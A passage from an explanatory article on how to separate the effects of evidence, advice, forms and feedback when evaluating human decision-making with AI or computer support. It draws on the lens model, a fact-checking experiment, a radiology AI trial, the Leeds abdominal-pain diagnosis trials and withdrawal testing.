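| Same material, better use of it | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

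In the second row, achievement rises although the clinician is just as consistent as before and weighs the cues just as well. In the third row, the clinician has improved but the material is no better. Achievement is the same in both rows, so an evaluator who measures only accuracy cannot tell them apart.

A recommendation can be one of the cues in the equation, and a good one raises *R*ₑ just as better evidence does, so the equation alone does not separate advice from evidence. An evaluator can calculate *R*ₑ with the test results alone, with the recommendations alone and with both to see how much each could contribute. The formula for the person's judgements shows how much weight the person gave to each.

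Advice can help even when it contains no new information. Researchers have built formulas that copy how a judge weighs the cues and apply those weights the same way every time. In the first row, such a formula would raise *R*ₛ from 0.8 to 1 and achievement from 0.43 to 0.54. In practice the improvement has generally been small, though Kaufmann and colleagues found a larger one after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. According to *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, inconsistency usually limits people's judgement more than bias does.

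However, *G* and *R*ₛ are not fixed traits of a person. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' assessments of patients described on paper with their assessments of simulated patients. The nurses were less accurate with the simulated patients because their *G* was lower, while their consistency hardly differed. If a new screen presents the same test results more clearly, *G* may rise immediately even if the clinician has learned nothing.

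The equation also explains little about how a person reaches a judgement, and *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* criticises this kind of model for that. Because the equation uses correlations, it suits estimates on a scale better than yes-or-no decisions, which need a logistic version such as the one in the study of nurses.

### Efficiency relative to an ideal observer

An ideal observer is an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information. In the lens model with *C* = 0, the highest accuracy a linear formula can reach is *r* = *R*ₑ. The clinician achieves 72% of that both before the new test results arrive (0.43 ÷ 0.60) and afterwards (0.58 ÷ 0.80). This percentage is a better measure than accuracy of how well a person uses information, because it accounts for how good the information was.

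For yes-or-no decisions, researchers on perception usually define efficiency with the measure of discrimination from the last section:

efficiency = (*d*′ of the person ÷ *d*′ of the ideal observer)²

Suppose a radiologist has a *d*′ of 1.5 on images that would allow an ideal observer 2.0, which is an efficiency of 56%. A new scanner then produces sharper images, raising the ideal observer's *d*′ to 2.8 and the radiologist's to 2.1. Efficiency is still 56%, but if half the patients have the disease and the radiologist sets the best threshold, the error rate falls from about 23% to 15%. If the radiologist had instead reached a *d*′ of 1.8 on the old images, the error rate would have fallen only to 18%, but efficiency would have risen to 81%. This second change would be the better sign that the radiologist now uses images more skilfully, even though it reduces errors less.

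Researchers who generate artificial images can calculate how well an ideal observer would perform. In a clinic, an evaluator has to estimate this by fitting a statistical model to past cases. A better model might extract more information from the same records, so the estimate may be too low and make the person look more efficient than they are. The person may also see things the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks, and could then appear more than 100% efficient.

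### When advice repeats what the person already knows

A perfectly rational person never does worse on average with extra information, because they can always ignore it. Real people can do worse. For squared error and some other common measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that

gain from advice = value of its new information − cost of misusing it

The first term is the most a rational person could gain from the advice on top of what they already know. The second is the average loss because the person doesn't respond to the advice as a rational person would. If the second term is larger, the advice makes decisions worse even though it is informative.

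Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, a kind of misuse in which a person treats advice as an independent second opinion when it rests partly on the same facts as their own judgment. In the running example, the clinician and the system are both wrong in 50 cases, compared with 20 if their errors were independent. A clinician who takes agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident and may skip a test that would have revealed a shared error.

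In their model, the person and the AI each average pieces of information from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. Suppose a doctor is estimating how severe a disease is. The doctor's knowledge of patients in general has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1, and each piece of information adds 0.1. The doctor has ten pieces. The AI has five, four of which the doctor already has, so λ is 0.8.

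| What the doctor uses | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The doctor's own ten pieces | 0.500 |
| Those and the AI's estimate, allowing for the overlap | 0.493 |
| Those and the AI's estimate, as if it were independent | 0.528 |
| Those and the one new piece, shown as evidence | 0.476 |

The AI's estimate helps this doctor very little even if used perfectly, and a doctor who ignores the overlap would do better without the estimate. The last row, which follows from the same assumptions, shows that the doctor gains more from seeing the one new fact than from an estimate that mixes it with four old ones. Seeing only the new fact also leaves nothing to count twice.

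The model assumes that people ignore overlap entirely and otherwise give advice the weight its accuracy deserves. Under these assumptions, advice always helps when the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if the AI is good enough. In the example, the AI would need more than twelve pieces, with the same overlap, before its estimate helped this doctor. Someone who also distrusts the AI will be helped or harmed less by its advice.

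### An experiment that separates the two

To find out what produced a gain, an evaluator can show or withhold the evidence and the advice separately. In this crossed, or factorial, design, the evaluator randomly assigns each case to one of four arms: neither, evidence only, advice only, or both. The design is especially useful when an organisation introduces several things at once, as hospitals did in the British trials of computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain, which the next section describes.

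A panel on the screen may help for reasons unrelated to its contents. The clinician may spend longer on the case, pay more attention to it, or feel more confident because help is available. To hold these effects constant, the evaluator can fill any empty space with neutral material of similar length, such as details already on the patient's chart, and give the panel the same heading and minimum viewing time in every arm. Adding a fifth arm with no panel lets the evaluator measure the effect of showing a panel at all. Clinicians may still notice that a neutral panel is useless, so the evaluator should ask them afterwards how much each panel helped. It is safer to make this comparison on stored cases than on real patients.

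Suppose the clinician's unaided error rate is still 20%, and the experiment gives these results, with 1,000 equally hard cases in each arm:

| Arm | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| No panel | 200 |
| Neutral panel | 190 |
| Evidence only | 160 |
| Advice only | 140 |
| Evidence and advice | 130 |

Extra time, attention and the belief that one is being helped account for 10 of the 70 errors that the full system removes. Compared with the neutral panel, evidence removes 30 errors, advice removes 50 and the two together remove 60. How much of the 60 is due to advice depends on whether the clinician already has the evidence. Adding advice removes 30 errors if they do and 50 if they don't. A hospital that already shows the evidence and is deciding whether to buy the advice should use the figure of 30.

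If the two effects simply added up, the clinician would make 190 − 30 − 50 = 110 errors with both. The difference between the actual figure and this one is the interaction:

130 − 160 − 140 + 190 = 20

The interaction is positive, so the combination removes 20 fewer errors than the sum of the separate effects. The recommendation may summarise the test results, so that each makes the other partly redundant. Or clinicians may stop reading the test results when a recommendation is available. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator can record how long clinicians look at the test results and check the cases where the advice was wrong. If clinicians have stopped reading the test results, the results will give little protection against wrong advice.

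A negative interaction would mean the combination removes more errors than the separate effects would suggest. This could happen if the test results help the clinician recognise bad recommendations. Evidence and advice could also each have no effect alone but a large effect together, as in the rare-disease example, where neither flag alone would lead to treatment.

Part of a positive interaction may be due to the scale. Better evidence alone leaves 84% of the errors, and better advice alone leaves 74%. If each reduced errors by the same percentage when combined as it does alone, the clinician would make about 118 errors with both, and the interaction would shrink from 20 to 12. An evaluator should choose the scale before the study.

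Estimating an interaction also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 separate cases in each arm, the 95% interval for the interaction of 2 percentage points runs from about −2.5 to 6.5. The evaluator would need about 5,000 cases in each arm to narrow the interval to 2 points either side. Giving the same cases to several clinicians in different arms would reduce the number of cases needed.

### The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment

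Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which of an AI fact-checker's outputs helped people decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was accurate. Their set had 1,918 sentences, and the reference standard was the majority view of three trained raters. The fact-checker, which they built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim in the sentence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement between the usable runs as its confidence.

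The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual people without help judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for help that would improve people's accuracy on these sentences.

They divided online workers into ten groups, with about 72 people in each. One group had no help. The others saw the search results alone, the search results with selected quotations, one of six combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or a "debate" in which the AI argued for both answers. All the groups could search the web themselves. These are the results for three groups:

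| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The paper also gives 69.3% for unaided accuracy in one place, but only 67.3% fits the split in the table. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

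Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit. Seeing only the evidence helped less when the AI was right, but did no measurable harm when it was wrong. People could apparently read quotations that had led the AI to the wrong verdict and still reach the right one. The AI may also have sometimes found good evidence and then reasoned badly about it.

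Extra time probably does not explain the gain from evidence. All forms of help slowed people down. Those who saw only the search results took longest, but they were right just 68.7% of the time. Lack of effort was not the main problem either. A bonus for accuracy raised unaided accuracy only to 68.9%, and people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still followed the AI too readily when it was wrong.

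The evidence for the overall gain of six points is moderate. Its *p*-value was 0.023, but Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group, and with that many comparisons, chance could produce at least one result this strong in up to about one experiment in five. Among people offered the bonus, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without scored 68.9%, a difference that was not significant. The harm from verdicts when the AI was wrong is much better established (*p* < 0.001).

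The experiment was also not fully crossed. No group saw the quotations and the verdict without the reasoning, so the results cannot show how evidence and a bare verdict interact. The AI also chose the quotations, so the "evidence only" group tested the effect of AI-selected evidence.

Jain and colleagues then used the AI's answers for the sentences where its confidence was high and gave people the rest. Accuracy on the full set was 89.3% when the people had no help and 91.3% when they had evidence. But the people with evidence did their ratings later, and earlier participants could take part again, so practice may explain some of the two-point gain.

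A later wave of experiments supports that suspicion. Individuals without help now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the earlier group had scored with evidence. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%.

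The rise in unaided accuracy looks like an improvement in people's own ability, and practice is the obvious explanation. The workers came from the same pool, and some had also done fact-checking for other teams at the company. But several other explanations are possible:

- Some of the workers had used the assistant in earlier experiments. They may have learned from it how to break a sentence into claims and search for each one.
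- People who were good at the task may have been more likely to come back. The average would then rise even if nobody had improved.
- Web search may have improved, or more people may have been asking a chatbot for help.
- Some people may have remembered sentences from before. This can explain little, because each person had rated only a small part of the set.

The paper's figures for majority votes add to the uncertainty because it gives both 80.6% and 84.7% for the first wave, compared with 85.8% for the later one. If 84.7% is right, combining several people's answers had already removed most of the errors that later disappeared, so the improvement would be mainly in consistency. But the two waves had different numbers of ratings per sentence, which affects how much a majority vote helps.

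Jain and colleagues were not testing whether the assistant had taught people anything, and their data cannot be used to separate the assistant's effect from the effect of practice.

The overlap model suggests why the assistant stopped helping. As people get better at finding sources themselves, they already know more of what the assistant shows them, so they gain less from its information. Its wrong verdicts can still mislead them as much as before. An evaluation from the first month may therefore overstate what a system adds a year later, even if the system has not become worse.

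### The radiology experiment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied advice and evidence in a full crossed design. The advice was an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The added evidence was the patient's history, which consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, and which the AI did not use. The 227 radiologists always saw the chest X-ray, and depending on the case they also saw the AI's estimate, the history, both or neither. The same radiologists appear in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. The version cited here is the latest, from August 2026, of a study first issued in 2023.

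The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019 but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.85. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates raised this to 0.88, which gives a rough idea of what an ideal user of both could have achieved.

The radiologists gave a probability for each disease, and Agarwal and colleagues measured how far it was from the reference standard, counted as 1 if the disease was present and 0 if it was absent. These are the averages for the two main types of abnormality, with lower figures being better:

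| | Without the AI's prediction | With the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 0.229 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 | 0.221 |

History reduced the average deviation by 0.009, or 4%, which was statistically significant. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, which was not significant. The interaction was 0.001 with a standard error of 0.005, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.009 to 0.011. There is no evidence here that the AI's predictions change the value of history, but the interval is wide enough that they could cancel the whole benefit.

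When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they were not ignoring it. They did better when the AI ruled out a disease with high confidence and worse when its confidence was low. These effects roughly cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at average performance would have concluded that the advice did nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists combined the AI's information with their own. In the best model, the radiologists gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (0.26) and their own nearly full weight (0.88). They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. If a disease is present in 15% of patients and the AI gives a probability of 30%, the AI's estimate alone more than doubles the odds of disease. But a radiologist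 who has already noticed the faint shadow behind that estimate and put the probability at 10% may have no reason to raise it. The radiologists tended to raise their estimates in such cases, and often became less accurate.

Differences in effort probably do not explain these results. The AI's predictions slowed the radiologists by only about 4%, and paying them for accuracy did not significantly change the effects. However, the experiment had no neutral panel, so it could not separate the effect of showing a panel from the effect of its contents.

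The benefit of history depends on the reference standard. The five experts who set it had seen the history, so radiologists who read the same notes might have agreed with them more often for that reason alone. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a standard based on the estimates of other participants who had seen only the X-ray. The benefit of history disappeared (a change of +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004), and the AI's predictions now appeared to do clear harm (+0.019). History may still be useful, because a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely and a standard that ignores the cough may be wrong about the patient. But an evaluator comparing evidence with advice should let the people who set the standard see both or neither. A later test or the patient's outcome is a better standard where one exists.

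The experiment also does not show that evidence is generally more useful than advice. The history and the AI's predictions contained different information, and a newer AI or a less informative history could have reversed the result. The fact-checking experiment is a fairer comparison in this respect, because the quotations and verdicts came from the same run of the same AI.

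## The British trials of computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain

Decades before the experiments on fact-checking and chest X-rays, British hospitals tried to find out how much of a gain in accuracy was due to a computer's advice. The program, developed at the University of Leeds, diagnosed acute abdominal pain. It came with a new form for recording symptoms, and some hospitals also gave doctors feedback on their performance. A rise in accuracy could therefore have at least three causes: the program's advice, the form and the feedback.

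Acute abdominal pain is hard to diagnose. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006), a review for the National Health Service, reports that about half the patients admitted to surgical wards with such pain have no identifiable cause and about a quarter have appendicitis. Surgeons who operate too readily remove healthy appendices, but waiting too long risks a perforation, in which an inflamed appendix bursts.

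### How the Leeds system worked

Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at Leeds began with the information that doctors collect. Hasman describes in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* how they checked whether different doctors interpreted each item the same way. They dropped the items on which doctors differed too much and wrote exact definitions for the rest. The resulting form had 36 items, such as where the pain started, how long it had lasted and whether the abdomen was rigid.

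A doctor who fills in such a form has to ask questions they might otherwise have skipped. The form makes the doctor collect more evidence, although it contains no advice or evidence about the patient. Hasman thinks the extra evidence is probably why the form alone improved doctors' performance.

The program compared the findings on the form with the records of past patients whose diagnosis was known. By 1986 it had 6,000 of them, from 13 countries. It used Bayes' theorem, which for two possible diseases says:

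odds after the findings = odds before × ratio for finding 1 × ratio for finding 2 × …

Each ratio is the frequency of a finding in one disease divided by its frequency in the other. Suppose the records contain 100 patients with appendicitis and 200 with non-specific pain, so the odds of appendicitis start at 1 to 2. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen occurs in 80% of the patients with appendicitis and 40% of those with non-specific pain, a ratio of 2. Tenderness when the doctor lifts a hand from the abdomen occurs in 60% and 15%, a ratio of 4. For a patient with both findings, the odds of appendicitis are ½ × 2 × 4, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The Leeds program did the same calculation for seven diagnoses, including non-specific pain, and listed their probabilities.

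The method treats the findings as independent within each disease, which makes the probability too extreme if tenderness and lower-right pain usually occur together. The result also depends on the starting odds. In a hospital where those odds are 1 to 8, the same two findings make appendicitis only 50% likely.

### The early results

In the first trial, published in 1972, the program correctly diagnosed 279 of 304 patients (91.8%). The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 cases (79.6%). The doctors did not see the program's output, so these figures give a system-alone error rate of 8.2% and an unaided error rate of 20.4%, but no team error rate. The system-alone rate still depended on the registrar, a doctor in specialist training, whose examination findings the program used.

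In a series of 552 patients published in 1974, doctors' own performance improved during the trial and fell back after it ended. According to a 1975 report, doctors' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84%, then reverted when the feedback stopped. Advice on the case at hand could not explain a rise in unaided accuracy, so something else about taking part must have helped.

*Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) reports a trial of the system in which emergency doctors diagnosed 1,196 patients using a structured sheet, and the computer diagnosed the same patients afterwards. Liu and colleagues describe this study and one from 1975 as "switchback" designs, which alternate periods with and without the intervention. They suspect that the 1977 study reuses data from the 1975 one, so the early evidence may come from fewer patients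 than it seems to.

### The eight-hospital trial

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger trial, with 16,737 patients in eight centres. It compared a baseline period before the system arrived with a test period afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, was right in 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% in the test period.

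In four of the centres, the researchers also tried to separate the effects of the package's parts by dividing 112 doctors into four groups. One group used only the forms, one also had the computer, one had the forms and feedback on their own performance, and one had all three.

| What the doctors had | Accuracy of the first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
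| Forms and feedback | No separate figure in the text |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or higher in every hospital |

Accuracy was 19.1 percentage points higher with the forms and the computer than at baseline. The forms account for 11.0 of those points, or 58%, and the computer for the other 8.1. If the 70 errors that disappeared in the running example split the same way, a paper form would have removed about 40 of them and the software about 30.

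Adams and colleagues concluded from a regression analysis that forms and computers contributed about equally. The table fits that conclusion if each contribution is measured as the proportion of errors removed. Forms cut the error rate from 54.3% to 43.3%, a fall of 20%, and the computer cut the remaining errors by 19%.

The design varies both the computer and feedback, but without the accuracy figure for forms and feedback alone, nobody can calculate how much feedback changes the computer's effect. Suppose accuracy with forms, feedback and the computer was 68%. If the missing figure is 60%, the computer adds 8 points whether or not doctors get feedback. If it is 66%, the computer adds only 2 points for doctors who already get feedback, and a hospital with a good feedback scheme would have little reason to buy it. The design also doesn't show what the computer would do without forms, since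 the program needed the information on them.

### Why the shares are uncertain

The forms' share is based on a weaker comparison than the computer's share. The doctors who used only forms and those who also used the computer were in the same trial, although Adams and colleagues do not say that they were randomly assigned. The baseline came from an earlier period, so the 11.0 points include the effects of any other changes in between. Junior posts in British hospitals usually lasted about six months, so many of the baseline doctors had probably moved on. In that case, the figures largely compare different people and cannot show that any one doctor improved.

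Part of the gain also came from better record-keeping, because the trial counted a missing diagnosis as an error even if the doctor had a correct one in mind. According to the paper, cases without a first diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%, although its figures for right and wrong diagnoses are consistent only with a fall from about 10% to 3%. If every newly recorded diagnosis was correct, this would explain between 7 and 12 of the 19.7 points gained across the whole trial. Some were surely wrong, so the true contribution is smaller. But firm wrong diagnoses also fell, from 44.0% to 31.3%, which better record-keeping cannot explain.

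The doctors were also learning during the trial. The paper plots each group's accuracy over six months as a learning curve, and a single average for the whole period mixes beginners with people who had used the form for months. If one group had more experience than another, that experience would explain part of the difference between their averages.

Doctors filled in the form for 77% of patients. Where the trial encouraged them to consult the computer, they or a research assistant did so in about three-quarters of cases. Dividing the computer's 8.1-point gain by three-quarters gives an unreliable estimate of about 11 points for the cases where somebody used it. Doctors sometimes skipped the computer because the diagnosis seemed obvious, so the cases where it was used were harder than average.

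The reference standard was the diagnosis at discharge. If a patient's appendix was removed, a pathologist can examine it to determine the diagnosis. If the patient recovers without surgery, the hospital team chooses the diagnosis, and may have read the first doctor's diagnosis and the computer's list. A clearly written first diagnosis may then influence the final one, so the two can agree more often without either becoming more accurate.

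Some other results do not depend on this kind of agreement. Among patients with appendicitis, perforations fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Among patients with non-specific pain who came directly to the surgical wards, the share who had an unnecessary operation fell from 25% to 10%. Patients therefore probably received better care, though these are still before-and-after comparisons. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

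People who know that researchers are watching them may also take more care. Adams and colleagues say that a staggered design in the four hospitals with separate groups corrected for this. Liu and colleagues argue that the centres used such different protocols that the trial was in effect eight separate studies, whose results the researchers should not have pooled.

### Was the computer's advice any good?

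In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested two versions of a diagnostic program on 6,962 cases in three Scottish hospitals. One was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and the other in 56% to 62%. Clinicians were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

A program that is less accurate than doctors can still help them if it is right about some patients they get wrong and they can tell when to believe it. But the figures for appendicitis that Liu and colleagues extracted from Sutton's study show little sign of such an advantage. Among 547 patients with appendicitis, the program missed 103 and the doctors 105. Among 4,451 patients without it, the program wrongly diagnosed it in 555 and the doctors in 423.

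Sutton measured the program alone, so the results do not contradict the gain in the eight-hospital trial. In that trial, the program was right in 68.2% of the cases in which someone used it, while doctors using forms were right in 56.7%. The two studies differed more in the accuracy of their doctors. Sutton's clinicians were as accurate as the English doctors were with the whole package. This suggests that the English baseline was unusually low, perhaps because diagnoses were missing and the doctors were inexperienced, and that a package that helped there might do little elsewhere.

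The program's own accuracy had also fallen far below the 91.8% of 1972. Hasman notes that hospitals differ in which patients they receive and in how their doctors understand the terms on the form. Different patients change the starting odds, and different understandings of the terms mean that a ratio calculated in one hospital may be wrong in another. The 1972 program also used registrars' findings, while the later trial relied on more junior doctors, and the program will make more mistakes if the doctor's examination is worse.

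Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern across 30 studies of decision tools for abdominal pain. They compared the tools by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with appendicitis divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about three times as high when developers tested their own tool as when somebody else did. It was about eight times as high when the tool was tested at the centre where it was developed as when it was tested at a different one. The share of appendicitis cases that the Leeds system recognised ranged from 53% to 99%.

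### Teaching packages and the figures from Whipps Cross

If doctors gain from what they learn by using a system, rather than from its advice on each case, teaching them beforehand should work as well. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, compared teaching with computer advice at Whipps Cross Hospital in London and Airedale General Hospital in Yorkshire, with 12,506 patients. Doctors did better with forms and the computer's advice than with forms alone. Those who had forms and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who had the advice.

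This is the best sign in the British studies that the doctors themselves could improve. After the teaching, they made their decisions without a recommendation on the screen, so any improvement from the package must have come from what they had learned. But the developers of the system ran the study, and the different methods of support were in use in different periods. The doctors also kept using the forms, so the study does not show how they would have done with neither form nor computer.

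In 1992, Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter published a study of how computer-aided diagnosis improves care. Liu and colleagues describe it as a trial that randomised 40 doctors to four groups. It was the only study they accepted for their review of effects on patients. These are the results they calculated from it:

| What the doctors had | Patients | Appendicitis cases recognised at first diagnosis | Patients admitted to hospital |
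|---|---|---|---|
| Neither forms nor computer | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% |
| Forms | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Forms and computer | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% |

In this trial, forms account for 14.0 of the 19.5 points (72%) gained with forms and computer. Liu and colleagues, summarizing the trial, say the major benefit came from a form that required doctors to record a diagnosis. Rates of perforation and unnecessary surgery did not differ significantly between the groups.

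The 1992 study is almost certainly not independent of the eight-hospital trial. Adams and colleagues reported that Whipps Cross saw 1,611 patients in the baseline period and admitted 689, then saw 3,583 in the test period and admitted 1,332. In the 1992 study, the group with neither forms nor computer has 1,610 patients and 689 admissions, and the other three groups add up to exactly 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions. The group without forms therefore seems to consist of the patients who came before the system arrived. Doctors may have been randomly assigned to have forms, the computer and feedback, but patients cannot have been randomly assigned to the earlier period.

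If that is right, the 14.0 points have the same weakness as the 11.0 points in the larger trial, and the two figures come partly from the same patients. Only the last three rows of the table allow a fair comparison, and they show little benefit from the computer. Doctors with the computer recognised 61 of 130 appendicitis cases (47%), and those with only forms recognised 39 of 92 (42%). The 95% interval for the difference is about −9 to 18 percentage points, and it would be wider after allowing for differences between doctors.

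The advice often came too late to affect the first diagnosis. Doctors in the computer groups used the computer in 50% of eligible cases and had its output before making their diagnosis in only 39%. A low estimate of the computer's contribution therefore partly reflects how inconvenient the computer was to use. Hasman reports that the desktop version took five minutes per patient, too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day.

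Use also declined once the novelty had worn off. Liu and colleagues report that doctors at one hospital from the eight-centre trial consulted the computer in 64% of cases at first and eventually in 10%. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, looked at seven health districts in north-west England that introduced the system in 1987. After a year, only two still used it routinely.

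Liu and colleagues estimate, on stated assumptions, that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer. Forms cost so little that they may well be better value even if their true effect is much smaller than 14 points. The evidence for that effect still comes mostly from a comparison with an earlier period, and they recommend further trials of paper against computer.

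### A gain that lasts only while the feedback lasts

In the 1975 report, doctors' unaided error rate fell from 27% to 16%, then rose again when the feedback stopped. By the test for claim (b), the doctors could do more alone while the feedback continued, where "alone" means without the computer's advice on the current case but still with the feedback. Whether the doctors had improved depends on why the gain disappeared.

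The doctors may have been capable of 84% accuracy all along and worked harder when someone checked their diagnoses. Adams and colleagues thought something like this had happened in their trial. They wrote that it would be "facile" to credit the computer with the whole improvement, because the package had created a climate that motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work correctly. If so, feedback led the doctors to use more of their ability without improving it.

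Another possibility is that feedback corrected mistakes the doctors could not notice on their own. A junior doctor who sends a patient home or to a ward may never hear the outcome. Hasman cites a study of an emergency department in which trainee doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right in less than 60% of cases. Doctors may learn from feedback that they often mistake one condition for another and correct for it, but need continued reminders to keep from slipping back.

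It is also possible that no doctor reverted. If the trained doctors left and new ones replaced them, average accuracy would fall even though every doctor who left had kept the whole gain.

The published averages of 73% and 84% fit all three explanations, but an evaluator with dated records for each doctor could tell them apart fairly well. If effort was the cause, accuracy should drop within days or weeks after doctors learn that the checks have stopped. If forgetting was the cause, accuracy should fall more slowly, especially for common conditions that doctors keep practising on. If staff turnover was the cause, accuracy should fall when new doctors arrive and stay level for those who remain.

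Suppose the clinician in the running example receives a monthly list of missed diagnoses, and unaided errors fall from 200 to 150 per 1,000 cases. When the lists stop, errors return to 200. If the hospital keeps sending the lists, it can plan for 150 errors per 1,000 cases during a computer outage, because a few hours without software do not undo the effect of last month's feedback. It should not expect the clinician to maintain that rate at a hospital that provides no feedback.

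## How to test the person once the system is taken away

In the running example, the clinician might now make 150, 200 or 250 errors in 1,000 cases when working alone. A withdrawal test, which measures a person's unaided performance after a period of using a system, would show how many. This is enough to test claim (b), that the person can do more alone than before. To find out whether the system caused the change, the evaluator also needs to test people who did the same work without it.

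### The steps of a withdrawal test

The evaluator first tests a group of clinicians unaided. Chance then decides which of them get the system. For some months, half of them work with it while the other half handle the same number and kind of cases without it. The evaluator then switches the system off and tests everyone unaided on new cases that are as hard as the first set. Suppose these are the results:

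| Group | Unaided error rate before | Unaided error rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the system | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| Practised without it | 20% | 15% | −5 points |

The clinicians who used the system have improved, so claim (b) is true of them. But they would probably have improved more without it, since the others gained two points more from ordinary practice. The system slowed the users' learning. This differs from deskilling, which is a fall in unaided performance caused by using a system, because nobody's performance fell.

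Without the comparison group, the evaluator would see only the fall from 20% to 17% and might credit the system with it. If the baseline were missing instead, the evaluator would have only the final 17% and 15% to compare, and could not tell whether the group that used the system had learned more slowly or the groups had differed from the start. Random assignment does not rule out a starting difference when groups are small.

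The two sets of cases also have to be equally hard. To ensure this, the evaluator can randomly split one pool of cases into two sets and have half of each group start with one set and half with the other.

Dropout can lower the average error rate even when nobody has improved. Suppose five clinicians have an unaided error rate of 15% and five have 25%, for an average of 20%. If three of the weaker five leave before the retest, the average falls to about 18%. The evaluator should therefore compare each remaining clinician with their own baseline and report the baseline scores of those who left. Even this may not be enough if more people leave one group than the other, because people who are struggling may be more likely to leave.

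The timing of the retest also affects the result. Clinicians used to seeing a box around every suspicious spot may search badly on the first day without the boxes and recover within a week, so an immediate test partly measures their surprise at losing the tool. A test after three months could miss a loss, because the clinicians may have regained the skill by practising alone. Testing on the first day and again after a month would show whether a loss is brief or lasting. Gains can also be temporary, as they were for the Leeds doctors, whose accuracy reverted when feedback stopped.

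A retest needs many cases. If one clinician's unaided error rate has risen from 20% to 25%, two tests of 100 cases each would typically give a 95% interval of about −7 to 17 percentage points for the change. With 1,000 cases in each test, the interval would be about 1 to 9 points. Making that many unaided decisions on real patients could harm them. Testing on stored cases avoids this harm where the task allows it. The next section covers ways to measure the person without removing the system.

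The choice of cases also determines which ability the retest measures. Retention means still being able to do the practised task, and transfer means applying what was learned to something new. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes near transfer, to unseen but similar tasks, from far transfer, to radically different ones. For a radiologist who has used software that finds wrist fractures, new wrist X-rays mainly test retention, ankle X-rays test near transfer, and brain scans would test much further transfer. The radiologist may still spot common fractures, which come up every day, but no longer spot a rare one that the software always caught, and a single average over both would hide that loss.

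### What the adenoma detection rate measures

Most of the field evidence on taking the system away comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist, a doctor or nurse, passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist then decides whether it is one and whether to remove it.

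The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which he or she finds at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 314,872 colonoscopies in which the rates of 136 specialists ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer. Doctors would like to know how many adenomas they miss, and the rate is therefore a useful proxy for that number.

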